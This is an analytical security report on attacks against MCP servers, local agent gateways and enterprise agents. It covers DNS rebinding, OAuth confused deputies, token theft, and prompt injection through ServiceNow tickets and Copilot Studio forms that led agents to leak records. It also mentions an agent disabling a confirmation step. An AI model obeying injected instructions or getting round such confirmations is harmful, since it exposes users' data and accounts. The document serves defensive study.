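The MCP Inspector's proxy accepted requests to run programs from anyone who could reach it. Lumelsky (2025) showed in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* that a public website could therefore make the proxy run a program the attacker chose, with the developer's rights. The developer only had to visit the site while the Inspector was running. The same-origin policy did not prevent the attack, because the program ran as soon as the request arrived, whether or not the page could read the response.

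The proxy resembles Hardy's compiler because it used its own authority on something an outsider had named. No model was involved. The documentation advised developers to run the tool only on trusted networks such as localhost, but this did not protect them from a page in their own browser. Lumelsky also found Inspector instances directly accessible from the internet.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-49596 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) rates its severity 9.4 out of 10 and attributes the flaw to missing authentication between the page and the proxy. Another researcher reported it to Anthropic in March 2025, about three weeks before Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, did so in April.

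Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw by making the proxy check the Host and Origin headers and require a session token, a secret that only the Inspector's own page should have. Lumelsky writes that the origin check fully blocks the attack from public websites. The token is still needed because programs other than browsers can send any Origin header.

The fix assumes that the Inspector's page is secure. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes how a malicious MCP server could exploit a flaw in such a page to run code inside it and steal the proxy's token. The proxy would then accept requests made with that token as genuine. The guidance recommends that pages validate the links they receive from servers and that proxies sandbox the programs they start.

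### Protection that was off by default

Most developers of MCP servers use an SDK for the network code, so the SDK's default settings affect many servers. Vulnerability records from December 2025 describe the same weakness in two of the official SDKs. Both included protection against DNS rebinding but left it off by default.

The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail* covers the TypeScript SDK, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) covers the Python SDK. A malicious website could call an affected server's tools and read its data on the user's behalf if the server used HTTP on localhost without authentication, which the protocol's guidance already advised against. Servers that used stdio were unaffected.

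The fixes came in version 1.24.0 of the TypeScript SDK and version 1.23.0 of the Python SDK. The Python fix applies automatically to servers created with the SDK's high-level interface and run on localhost. Developers who assemble a server from lower-level parts still have to configure the protection. The official Go SDK had the same unsafe default until version 1.4.0, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-34742 Model Context Protocol Go SDK*.

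In July 2026, OSV recorded a related gap in the Python SDK. An older WebSocket component, which was never part of the MCP standard, did not check the Host or Origin header. Version 1.28.1 added these checks but left them off by default, so updating to it alone does not protect an existing server. The SDK's second major version removes the component.

CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software automatically, has an official MCP server that developers download more than 142,000 times a month. Pluto Security found that the server checked neither header, so a malicious page could use DNS rebinding to control the developer's CircleCI account with the token the server already held. Pluto Security also describes a memory service for AI assistants that let any website read, change and delete stored memories. A false memory written this way could mislead the assistant long after the user had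 closed the page.

The July 2026 version of the MCP specification requires HTTP servers to check the Origin header, but only recommends that they authenticate every connection. A server can therefore comply and still accept requests from any program on the machine. Listening only on localhost is also only a recommendation. Pluto Security found that a widely used MCP server for Atlassian's Jira and Confluence listened on every network interface when it ran over HTTP, and required no authentication. Anyone on the same Wi-Fi network could send it requests, which it would carry out with the user's Atlassian token.

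### The OpenClaw gateway

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. Its gateway, a local WebSocket server, runs the agent's sessions, stores its settings and connects it to other devices. The user's phone and other computers can register with the gateway as nodes and let it run commands, use the camera or read contacts. Unlike the Inspector's proxy, the gateway authenticated its clients, with either a password or a long random token.

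Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), published on 26 February, describes how a website could take control of an OpenClaw agent. OpenClaw's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), identifies three causes. The gateway did not check the origin of some kinds of client. It did not limit password attempts from localhost, so code on a web page could keep guessing. After a successful guess, the gateway approved the page as a trusted device without asking the user, as it did for other local clients.

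Each exception made sense for the command-line tool and the desktop app, which connect from localhost. But the gateway relaxed its checks for any connection from localhost, including one from a hostile page in the user's browser.

OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. The gateway now checks the origin of direct browser connections, limits password attempts from browsers even on localhost, and no longer silently approves browser clients other than its own control page.

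Oasis Security says any website the developer visits could launch the attack. The advisory calls it "serious, but conditional", because it worked only if the gateway used a password and the attacker guessed it. A long random token would have withstood the guessing. These conditions probably partly explain why severity ratings differ. OSV lists the flaw as 7.5 (high) under one version of the standard scoring system and 5.7 (medium) under a newer version.

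NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail* links CVE-2026-32025 to OpenClaw's advisory for the flaw that Oasis Security reported. Some accounts call this flaw CVE-2026-25253, but GitLab's database shows that number belongs to an earlier flaw, which OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) describes. The earlier flaw allowed credential theft. A malicious link could make OpenClaw's control page send the gateway's token to an attacker, who could then use it to control the gateway. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.1.29 by asking the user to confirm any new gateway address.

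There is no good evidence that anyone used the later flaw against real users. Oasis Security demonstrated it in a test, and neither OpenClaw's advisory nor SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Vulnerability Allowed Websites to Hijack AI Agents* reports any attacks. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-32025* reproduces an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". Attacks could still have gone unnoticed, because the gateway did not log failed password attempts from localhost.

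### What control of a gateway provides

An attacker who controls one tool server can normally use only that server's credentials. An attacker who controls the gateway can use all the tools, because the gateway passes the user's requests to an agent that already holds the credentials for them. Oasis Security's examples include searching the user's Slack messages for API keys (passwords for programs), copying files from connected devices and running commands on any paired node. The attacker needs neither a Slack password nor a flaw in the user's phone, because Slack receives the request from the user's usual account and the phone receives the command from the gateway it was paired with.

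This is lateral movement in a fuller sense than most attacks through an agent's text. In the GitHub demonstration, the attacker had to plan ahead and hope that the model would follow the instructions in the hostile issue. Someone with an operator session can give the agent one instruction, read the answer, and then choose the next one. Training a model to distrust instructions in tool results would do little to prevent this, because the attacker's messages arrive through the channel meant for the user.

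The login is especially important in OpenClaw because OpenClaw trusts authenticated operators and installed plugins unless a separate restriction applies. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), a July advisory for another flaw, describes this as a "trusted-operator model". This trust is reasonable for a personal assistant with one user, but it means that a stolen or guessed login exposes almost everything. The July flaw also involved localhost: OpenClaw could send the gateway's credentials to a local address that the AI model had supplied, and any program listening there could have received them.

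### When one local agent reaches another

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) published a case in which one agent on a developer's machine gave a hostile web page access to another agent tool, AutoGen Studio. AutoGen Studio is a prototype interface for building agents with AutoGen, Microsoft Research's agent framework. Microsoft's researchers ran it beside an agent that summarised web pages. When that agent opened the hostile page in its automated browser, code on the page connected to AutoGen Studio and made it start a program under the developer's account. Microsoft calls the technique AutoJack and describes the browsing agent as a confused deputy.

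AutoGen Studio accepted connections only from local origins, and Microsoft says the page passed this check because the agent's browser was on the same machine. That explanation is incomplete, because a browser normally sends the origin of the page it has loaded, wherever the browser runs. Microsoft also mentions agents that make network requests through a code-execution tool. These agents can bypass the check more easily because the tool can send any origin.

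Turning on AutoGen Studio's optional login didn't protect its MCP connection either. The code that enforced the login skipped that connection on the assumption that it would be checked separately, but nobody had written that check. Pluto Security reports the same kind of omission in nginx-ui, a control panel for web servers, where the main application required a login but one MCP address did not. That flaw affected servers open to the internet, and reports of real attacks followed.

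Like the Inspector's proxy, AutoGen Studio started whatever program the connection specified. In the fixed version, the server stores the program's details in advance, and the connection can refer to them only by a random identifier. MCP requests now also go through the normal login check, but this helps only if the developer has turned authentication on. The vulnerable code never appeared in a packaged release, so it affected only people who had built AutoGen Studio from its development source.

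Browser extensions can also reach local tools. The security company Koi noticed an extension communicating with an MCP server on a user's machine. That extension showed no sign of being malicious, but Koi built another to test what was possible. Koi's extension could use the tools of a local file server and a Slack server without special permissions or authentication.

Removing the network port does not always keep other local programs out. Claude's browser extension receives requests from programs such as Claude Code through a named pipe on Windows and a similar local socket on macOS. Websites cannot connect to these channels, but any program running under the user's account can. *How we hijacked a browser through Claude's Chrome extension* (Hand, 2026) describes using the Windows pipe to run code in pages where the user was logged in. The extension asked for permission before acting on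 a new site, but it stored the answers in an unsigned file that the attacking program could edit. An agent had disabled GitHub Copilot's confirmation step in a similar way.

Anthropic closed Hand's report because the attack requires the attacker to already be running code on the user's machine. This is a common position in software security, since a hostile program with the user's rights can do serious damage without using a browser extension. The argument is weaker on machines where an agent runs commands under the user's account, because hostile code can then run without the user installing anything. Hand suggests requiring a secret for each session, but notes that verifying clients becomes harder when other applications, such as Visual Studio Code, contain Claude.

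AutoJack and the experiments by Koi and Hand were demonstrations on the researchers' own machines, and none of the three accounts reports an attack on a real victim.

### Comparing the defences

The fixes protect against different callers. The table compares what each defence does when someone tries to connect to a local service.

| Defence | Another computer on the network | A website in the user's browser | Another program run by the user |
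|---|---|---|---|
| Listening only on localhost | Blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Host and Origin checks | Can forge the headers | Blocked | Can forge the headers |
| A secret for each client | Blocked without the secret | Blocked without the secret | Blocked unless it can read the secret |
| Stdio instead of a port | Blocked | Blocked | No port to connect to |
| Container or virtual machine | Depends on which ports are open | Depends on which ports are open | Depends on which ports are open |
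| Browser permission prompt | Not blocked | Blocked unless the user allows it | Not blocked |

Stdio is the simplest choice for a tool with a single host. If a server needs a port, a secret offers the broadest protection, provided it is long, random and required on every connection. It works like the secrets that websites put in their forms. The protocol's guidance also suggests sockets with restricted access, but Hand's experiment shows that restricting access by user account doesn't distinguish between that user's programs.

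Anyone who has a server's secret can usually use everything the server offers. If each client had its own secret, the server could give each one only the tools it needs, which would be closer to a capability. For example, a phone app that only sends messages to the agent would not need permission to change the gateway's settings. The fixes for the Inspector and OpenClaw changed who can get access, but a client with access can still do as much as before.

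Microsoft recommends separating the browsing agent from the developer's own identity by running it under another user account, in a container or in a virtual machine. A separate account is the weakest of the three because it shares localhost with the developer's account, although it can stop the agent from reading the developer's files, including any secrets stored there. A container or virtual machine normally has its own localhost, so a page that the agent opens inside one cannot reach the developer's services unless someone has connected the two environments.

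Isolation also doesn't protect credentials that the isolated service needs. If OpenClaw's gateway ran in a container with access to Slack and the user's phone, an attacker who took over the gateway could still use both. The container would protect the computer's other files and programs.

### Permission prompts in browsers

Browser makers have begun to restrict websites' access to local services. In browsers with these restrictions, a public website needs the user's permission to connect to a program on the user's machine or to another device on the local network. MDN's documentation page *Local network access* lists a separate permission for each type of connection and states that the restrictions cover WebSockets.

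Chrome began restricting ordinary requests with version 142 in October 2025 but did not restrict WebSockets until version 147 in April 2026, according to Visualware, whose network tests the change affected. Chrome's prompts therefore did not cover the OpenClaw attack when Oasis Security disclosed it in February. Edge, Brave and Opera use the same underlying browser as Chrome and have the same restriction.

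Firefox turned on its protection by default for desktop users in version 153 and extended it to WebSockets in version 154, according to CyberInsider. Version 154 came out on 18 August 2026 (MDN, *Firefox 154 release notes for developers*, 2026). Safari did not enforce such restrictions when Visualware described Chrome's change in the spring. Android WebView, which displays web pages inside Android apps, doesn't support them either, according to *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026), the announcement of Chrome's WebSocket change.

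The prompts should also interrupt DNS rebinding, because Chrome's rules apply even when a public-looking name resolves to a local address.

A prompt still leaves the decision to the user, who may have little information to base it on. According to QZ, which makes a local program that websites connect to, Chrome's prompt says that a site wants to "Access other apps and services on this device". The wording doesn't identify the program or what the site could do with it, and clicking "allow" would grant much more access on a computer running an agent gateway than on one with only a printer utility. Users have reason to allow access because legitimate sites also make such connections, some of them to detect fraud. In the discussion of Chrome's change, a developer said that roughly 0.1 percent of usage involved a local WebSocket.

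OSV's entry on the Python SDK warns that the prompts do not replace checks by the server. The prompts have no effect on programs other than browsers, and Koi points out that extensions were exempt from an earlier Chrome restriction on access to private networks. When an agent runs an automated browser, there may be nobody at the screen to answer a prompt, so the agent's developer has to decide in advance whether to allow local connections. An agent that tests websites on the developer's own machine needs those connections to work.

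## Tokens and consent in the Model Context Protocol

Remote MCP servers can identify their callers through OAuth, which gives a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. OAuth lets a server confirm that a caller has a valid token, but it does not guarantee that the user approved that caller. MCP's security guidance describes a confused deputy problem in which the user consented to a different program.

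### How OAuth works

Suppose a user wants an assistant to read reports in an online file store that offers its tools through a remote MCP server. In OAuth's terms, the host's connection to that server is the client, and the MCP server is the resource server, which protects the files. The user logs in at the authorization server, which issues tokens to the client. The file store may run that server itself or rely on another company.

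The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client gets an access token. The client first calls the MCP server without a token. The server rejects the request and returns information for finding the authorization server. It can also specify the required permission, such as `files:read`. The client then opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser, where the user logs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client includes this token in every later request.

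A token's scope is what it permits, in this case reading files but not changing them. Its audience is the service that should accept it, here the file store's MCP server. The client must specify that server's address both when it sends the user to log in and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. The server must reject tokens meant for any other service.

If the user later asks the assistant to correct a report, the server replies that this requires `files:write`, and the client can request a new token. The specification has the client request the new scope together with every scope it requested before, so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. This procedure only adds scopes, so a token that starts out narrow tends to become broader with use.

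MCP's authorisation rules are optional. Servers that use stdio should take their credentials from their environment instead. A remote server can comply with the specification without any authorisation, so the open servers that Zhou and colleagues found, about two in five, did not necessarily violate it.

### A proxy that reuses consent

Some MCP servers are proxies for another company's service. Such a proxy is a resource server for the user's host and a client of the outside service. The survey by Zhou and colleagues suggests that this arrangement is common, but does not show how many proxies have the flaw described here.

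Every OAuth client has an identifier. The outside service may not let programs register themselves, so the proxy uses one fixed identifier there for all its users and all their hosts. But the proxy may let new clients register automatically, so that users don't have to register them by hand. When a user first approves access, the outside service may store a cookie in the browser so that the user doesn't have to approve it again. The cookie records consent for the proxy's identifier, but it cannot record which client the proxy was acting for, because the outside service receives the same identifier every time.

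Consent that a user gave while connecting one client can therefore let in another client that the user never approved. If an attacker registered the second client, the attacker may be able to use the outside service as that user. The outside service accepts the request because the proxy's identifier is correct and the user consented to the proxy. The proxy accepts the client because it is registered, but anyone can register a client. Neither the service nor the proxy checks whether this user approved this client. This is close to MITRE's definition of a confused deputy.

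To close the gap, the proxy must get the user's consent for each client before it sends the user to the outside service. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance requires the proxy to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and to check it first. The proxy's consent page must show the client's name, the access it requests and the address that will receive the result, which must exactly match the one the client registered. The proxy must not set the cookie that tracks an approved login until the user has agreed, because setting it earlier would make the consent page ineffective.

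The consent page still depends on the user noticing something wrong. A client can register under a familiar name, so the receiving address is probably better evidence of who is asking. However, many users will not know which address to expect.

The July 2026 specification deprecates automatic registration in favor of client ID metadata documents. A client's identifier is then a web address where its developer publishes the client's name and receiving addresses, which links the client to a domain that the authorization server can check. But anyone with a website can publish such a document, so a proxy with one fixed identifier still seems to need consent for each client. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that these documents cannot by themselves prevent impersonation when the receiving address is on localhost, as it often is for desktop programs.

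### Why a server may not pass on a token

A proxy receives one token from the client and needs another for the outside service. A developer could skip the second token and forward the first, which the guidance calls token passthrough. The specification forbids this and requires a separate token from the outside service's authorization server.

Passthrough looks a little like Hardy's solution, because the caller supplies the authority for its own request. But an access token may cover a whole account, rather than the one resource a capability refers to. The proxy, or anyone who obtained a copy of the forwarded token, could use it for anything within its scope.

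The guidance gives several reasons for the ban. The outside service might treat the request as the proxy's own, or treat the token as already checked by the proxy, and so accept a request that nobody has checked. Its logs may show the wrong source, which makes an incident harder to investigate. If clients can use the same token directly with the outside service, they can bypass any limits or monitoring at the proxy. Someone with a stolen token can also extract data through a proxy that doesn't check tokens.

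Checking a token's audience also limits lateral movement. An attacker who takes over the file store's MCP server can copy the tokens that clients send it. The user's mail server will reject those tokens if it checks their audience, even if the same authorization server issues tokens for both services. Without the check, the attacker might be able to use the stolen tokens at every server that trusts the same issuer.

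The attacker can still use the copied tokens at the file store until they expire. The compromised server may also hold its own credentials for other services, and audience checks will not stop the attacker from using them there. Audience checks therefore limit movement between MCP servers much more than movement from a server to the services behind it.

It also needs the authorization server's support. Clients must specify the intended server whenever they request a token, but the authorization server may not support this. The IETF's *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2025), a draft standard, notes that a client has no practical, interoperable way to confirm that the token it receives is valid for the intended resource. The draft would have authorization servers identify the resource in their reply. For now, the MCP server has to reject any token that it cannot verify was meant for it.

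### Five versions of the rules

The first MCP specification had none of these rules. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) left authentication and authorisation out of the core protocol and let clients and servers agree on their own methods. The table summarises the official specifications and changelogs.

| Specification | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No common rules |
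| March 2025 | An optional framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | MCP servers become resource servers, and clients must specify which server a token is for |
| November 2025 | Client ID metadata documents, and requests for further scopes as the client needs them |
| July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer if the reply includes it, and automatic registration is deprecated |

The Model Context Protocol added a new authorization framework in March 2025. The protocol's *Authorization* (2025) allowed a server to be both a client of an outside service and the authorization server for its own clients, which is the arrangement behind the proxy problem. It included instructions for such servers to validate receiving addresses and consider the security implications of "token chaining", but it had no rule requiring consent for each client and no explicit rule about a token's audience.

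The June revision of the protocol requires clients to specify the target server, to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It also added the page of security best practices. Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist who worked on the revision, noted that MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle logins, because a dedicated authorization server would do both. This was sensible, because a developer who wants to offer a few tools shouldn't have to build a login system.

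The July 2026 version addresses mix-up attacks, which can arise when one host uses many servers. Each server may rely on a different authorization server, and an attacker might control one of those authorization servers. The attacker gets the client to send that authorization server a code or token that an honest one issued. To prevent this, the client must record which authorization server it is sending the user to. If the reply identifies its issuer, the client must check that the issuer matches the recorded server before using the code. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes this as a low-effort defence against attacks that are more common when one client connects to many servers.

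The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog makes this check mandatory for clients when an issuer is present, but only advises authorization servers to include an issuer. The November Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog does not mention the check. Press accounts conflict on when it became mandatory. Dhamsania lists it as a requirement of the July 2026 version, but later in the same article advises developers to add it "ahead of it becoming mandatory".

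If an authorization server has advertised that it includes the issuer in its replies, the client must reject a reply without one. If the server has not advertised this, the client accepts a reply without an issuer and proceeds without the protection of the check. According to the specification, a future version is expected to require the issuer in every reply. Clients also must not reuse credentials from one authorization server at another.

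The same version removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, can now return an identifier for it, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The identifier is therefore visible in the model's context, where hostile text could influence how the model uses it. If possession of the identifier were enough to open the basket, it would have the same weakness as a capability that is just a string of bits. The guidance therefore forbids servers from treating possession as authentication and recommends that they tie each identifier to the user whose token they have verified.

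New rules don't change servers that are already running. MCP's policy keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months, so automatic registration will remain in the protocol until at least July 2027. The proxy problem can persist for as long as any proxy supports automatic registration without getting consent for each client.

### What the NSA and OWASP add

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published its guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), in May, two months before the protocol's latest specification. The guidance warns that many implementations have no authentication, and that those with it often do not separate permission to read data from permission to change or delete it. It also criticises the protocol for not specifying how to refresh tokens, revoke them or prevent their reuse.

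The November 2025 Model Context Protocol specification required authorization servers to rotate the refresh tokens of public clients. A refresh token lets a client get new access tokens without asking the user again, and public clients are programs, such as desktop applications, that cannot reliably protect a credential of their own. The NSA cites this version, so it goes slightly too far when it says that the core specification has no mandatory rules for managing tokens over their lifetime. But the specification only recommended short lifetimes for access tokens, so an authorization server could comply and still issue access tokens that last for months.

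The NSA also points out that a server the user already trusts can often gain new functions or access to new data without another prompt. The trivia server in the WhatsApp test exploited this kind of gap by changing its tool description. Harmless updates can also give a server more access than the user agreed to.

Several of the NSA's recommendations go beyond the specification:

- Sort tools and data into trust zones, so that tools for public data such as weather are separate from tools for health records.
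- Sign sensitive messages and give them an expiry time, so that nobody can alter them or send them again later.
- Log every tool call with its exact arguments and the identities involved.
- Send outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits only specified destinations.

Trust zones are probably the most useful of these against a misled agent, because they limit which tools hostile text can reach. Signatures would help much less, because if hostile text leads the model to propose a harmful call, the host will still give that call a valid signature.

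OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has a Top 10 for MCP that is still in beta. Its first category is token mismanagement and secret exposure. According to Dhamsania, this includes credentials written into code and secrets kept in a model's memory, which an attacker can often retrieve through prompt injection. The second category is privilege escalation through scope creep. MCP's rule for requesting more scopes could lead to this if nobody reviews the permissions a client has accumulated.

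LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / MCP Top 10* lists the remaining categories, which include tool poisoning, authentication failures, gaps in auditing and shadow deployments. Dhamsania cites a comparison with the NSA's guidance in which two of the ten categories concern text that an agent reads and acts on, and the other eight concern the infrastructure around the agent, such as credentials and identity. This split suggests that a company could give too much attention to prompt injection and too little to where it keeps its tokens, although counting categories doesn't show how much harm each one causes.

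### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers copied data from hundreds of companies without needing to mislead a model. They used OAuth tokens from Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot for corporate websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where companies keep customer records, and the Drift platform held the tokens for those connections.

The intrusion began with Salesloft's GitHub account, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. The attackers had access to the company's development platform between March and June 2025, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and obtained tokens for many customers' connections, Cyber Daily reports. From about 8 to 18 August, they used these tokens to export Salesforce data. Google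 told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) published Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, on 26 August. Two days later, they advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised, because the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, the attackers had used some of those tokens on 9 August to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes.

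SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers searched the exported data for more credentials, including keys for Amazon Web Services and the data platform Snowflake. Each key could give them access to another system, allowing lateral movement in the traditional sense.

In the Drift case, the attackers presented stolen bearer tokens directly to Salesforce, which accepted them, so no deputy was confused. Google found that the incident did not involve a vulnerability in Salesforce's platform. Checking each token's audience would not have stopped the attackers, because they used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce. Asking for consent for each client would not have helped either, because the customers had approved Drift. Short-lived access tokens alone would have offered limited protection, since the attackers also stole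 refresh tokens.

The effective response was to revoke the tokens. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft asked customers on 20 August to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens, but its notice did not say they had been stolen. Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens and removed the app from Salesforce's marketplace. Google revoked the affected email tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace.

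Google Cloud also advised customers to replace any credentials they found in the exposed data and to limit how long Salesforce sessions last. Salesloft reports it replaced its own and its customers' credentials, improved its logging, shortened sessions on internal systems and reduced privileges to the minimum each function needs. These steps can stop stolen tokens from working and make another theft less damaging, but they cannot recover data the attackers already copied.

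### When the token is valid and the request is not

In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, Nik Kale, an engineer who contributes to standards for agent identity, describes an agent whose credentials are all short-lived and limited in scope, with a complete record of who delegated authority to it. A user asks the agent to summarise a PDF. Text hidden in the document leads it to change a customer's email address to one an attacker controls and trigger a password reset. Kale argues that such credentials and records can establish who is making a request, but not whether anyone asked for it.

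A narrower token would have prevented this attack, because summarising a PDF does not require permission to edit customer records. But an agent that also maintains those records needs that permission for other tasks, and the host may already have a token that grants it when the user asks for the summary. If the user had asked the agent to update the customer's record from the PDF, even a token obtained just for that task would have permitted the attacker's change.

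Kale proposes a signed record that combines the user's original request with the operation it calls for. Software outside the model creates the record and attaches it to every tool call, and the tool rejects any operation that does not match. In a session that began with a request for a summary, the tool would reject a change of address. However, the software has to work out which operations an ordinary sentence calls for. The record also would not stop the attack if the user had asked for an update, because the operation would match and only the address would be wrong. Catching the wrong address requires checking the call's arguments.

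Kale also suggests splitting important actions into a draft and a separate commit step. The commit tool checks that the agent created the draft recently, and can require a person's approval. Kale argues that this works because the tool checks the session's state, which nobody can confuse the way they can confuse a model. That seems too optimistic, because a misled agent could create a draft and then commit it. Without a person's approval or a check on the new address, the tool would find a recent draft and a valid token and send the customer's password reset to the attacker.

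## Attacks that pass through further agents: ServiceNow, Copilot Studio and Cline

A company can limit the damage from a misled agent by giving it a narrow job and few tools. This protection fails if the agent can get a more powerful agent to act for it or leave something behind that a more privileged program will use. In three cases from late 2025 and early 2026, the first agent that hostile text reached was a route to a second agent, a company's mail system and a software release process, respectively.

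### ServiceNow: one agent enlists another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage IT requests and other internal work. Its Now Assist platform adds AI agents that can call on each other for help. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, showed that a user with very little access could exploit this feature to read a record that ServiceNow's access rules hid from them.

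Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One read incident tickets to categorise them. The other could read, create and update records across many tables. Costello also created a low-privileged user who could file tickets but couldn't read other people's.

As that user, Costello filed a ticket with instructions in its description. When the administrator had the first agent work on the ticket, it enlisted the second agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the low-privileged user's own ticket, where the user could read them.

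The access rules allowed each step because Now Assist agents run by default with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, in this case the administrator. That default would stop the employee in Siu and colleagues' salary example, but here the instructions came from someone else, who only had to wait for a user with more access to start an interaction.

Under Hardy's remedy, the administrator would have given the agents a capability only to the ticket being categorised. The agents could not then have opened the restricted ticket, which the attacker could identify only by its number.

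### Why the agents could find each other

Agents on Now Assist can enlist each other when three conditions hold, and ServiceNow's default settings met all of them:

- The language model supports discovery. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model and one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
- The agents belong to the same team. ServiceNow grouped them automatically when someone deployed them to the same channel, such as the standard chat assistant.
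- Each agent is marked as discoverable. ServiceNow applied this mark when someone published an agent.

One background component manages the task and delegates parts of it, and another, the Orchestrator, searches the team for the most suitable agent. Costello writes that most users and even administrators don't realise these components exist. An administrator who hadn't given the first agent a tool for updating other records could reasonably have assumed that a hostile ticket couldn't make it update one.

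In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. Agents also emailed the contents of records outside the system where external email was enabled. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Costello gives no success rates and describes no attacks on real customers, so the tests show what the defaults allowed but not how reliably an attacker could have exploited them.

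ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain it. Costello also describes it as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" (The Hacker News, 2025).

ServiceNow has a point, since cooperating agents are useful and administrators can change the settings. But few administrators will change a setting they don't know about. Existing agents also stay grouped until someone reads the new documentation and separates them.

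AppOmni recommends separating agents into teams, each with only the agents needed for one task. It also recommends supervised mode, in which the user reviews an action before it happens, for any tool that can change records or send email. Administrators should also check a setting, off by default in ServiceNow, that makes all of an agent's tools run without supervision if any one of them does.

AppOmni has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a product for monitoring ServiceNow's agents, which it announced on 19 November, the month the findings made the news (AppOmni, 2025). But separate teams and supervised mode can be used without that product.

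### Copilot Studio: from a web form to company mail

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build agents and connect them to their own data. This case involved only one agent, but it was connected to two other services. *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (VentureBeat, 2026) describes how the security company Capsule Security tested an agent that handled submissions to a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists within a company.

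An outsider entered instructions in the form's comment field. The agent then looked up customer data in connected SharePoint lists and emailed it to the outsider through Outlook. The data included names, addresses and phone numbers, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026).

The outsider had permission only to fill in the form. The agent's SharePoint connection authorized it to read the lists, and its Outlook connection authorized it to send the email. Copilot Studio joined the form's text directly to the agent's instructions, and the outsider's text imitated a system message.

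Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the data still got out. Data-loss prevention software, which looks for confidential information on its way out of a company, didn't react because the agent sent the email through an Outlook action it was allowed to use.

Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Microsoft and Salesforce Address AI Agent Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities* (2026). Microsoft published the flaw a week later as CVE-2026-21520. Capsule released the details on 15 April, the same day it publicly launched a product that checks agents' tool calls.

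Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10. In the record, CISA lists no known exploitation but considers the attack easy to automate. Microsoft labels the flaw's severity "Critical", as STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) shows.

### What the Copilot Studio patch left open

Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. VentureBeat's headline refers to Capsule's tests, in which the agent sent the data despite the safety warning, though it could be read to mean that data kept leaking after the fix. Nobody has shown that the reported attack still works.

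Microsoft doesn't explain in its record how the fix works. It might separate form text from instructions more reliably, filter certain kinds of text or restrict the email action. These would protect customers to very different degrees, because a filter may miss new wording, while a restriction on email would still apply if the model were misled. Microsoft classifies the flaw as command injection, but David C's comparison with SQL injection suggests that it will be harder to fix than most flaws in that category.

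The fix also required no change to the agents customers had built. An agent connected to customer lists and outgoing mail presumably kept both connections, so an attacker who got hostile text to it another way could still try to use them. Sharbat (2025), in *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, had already described data theft through a Copilot Studio agent, following an analysis of a customer service agent built by the consulting firm McKinsey. That agent started work on any incoming email. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, an account of the same research, dates the start of the case to February 2025, nine months before Capsule's discovery.

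Salesforce blocked one way of getting data out of its agent platform, Agentforce, but another remained. In September 2025, researchers at Noma disclosed an attack that sent data to an outside web address, and Salesforce responded by allowing only trusted addresses. Capsule later got customer data out by email. In its test, an outsider filled in a public sales enquiry form, and an employee later asked the agent to review the enquiry. The agent retrieved many potential customers' records and emailed the records out. Capsule found no limit on how many it would send.

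Accounts differ on whether Salesforce fixed this. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that both companies issued patches. VentureBeat, drawing on Capsule's research, reports that Salesforce had fixed only the earlier web route and issued no advisory for the email route. According to CSO Online, Salesforce called the email route "configuration-specific" and pointed to optional human approval.

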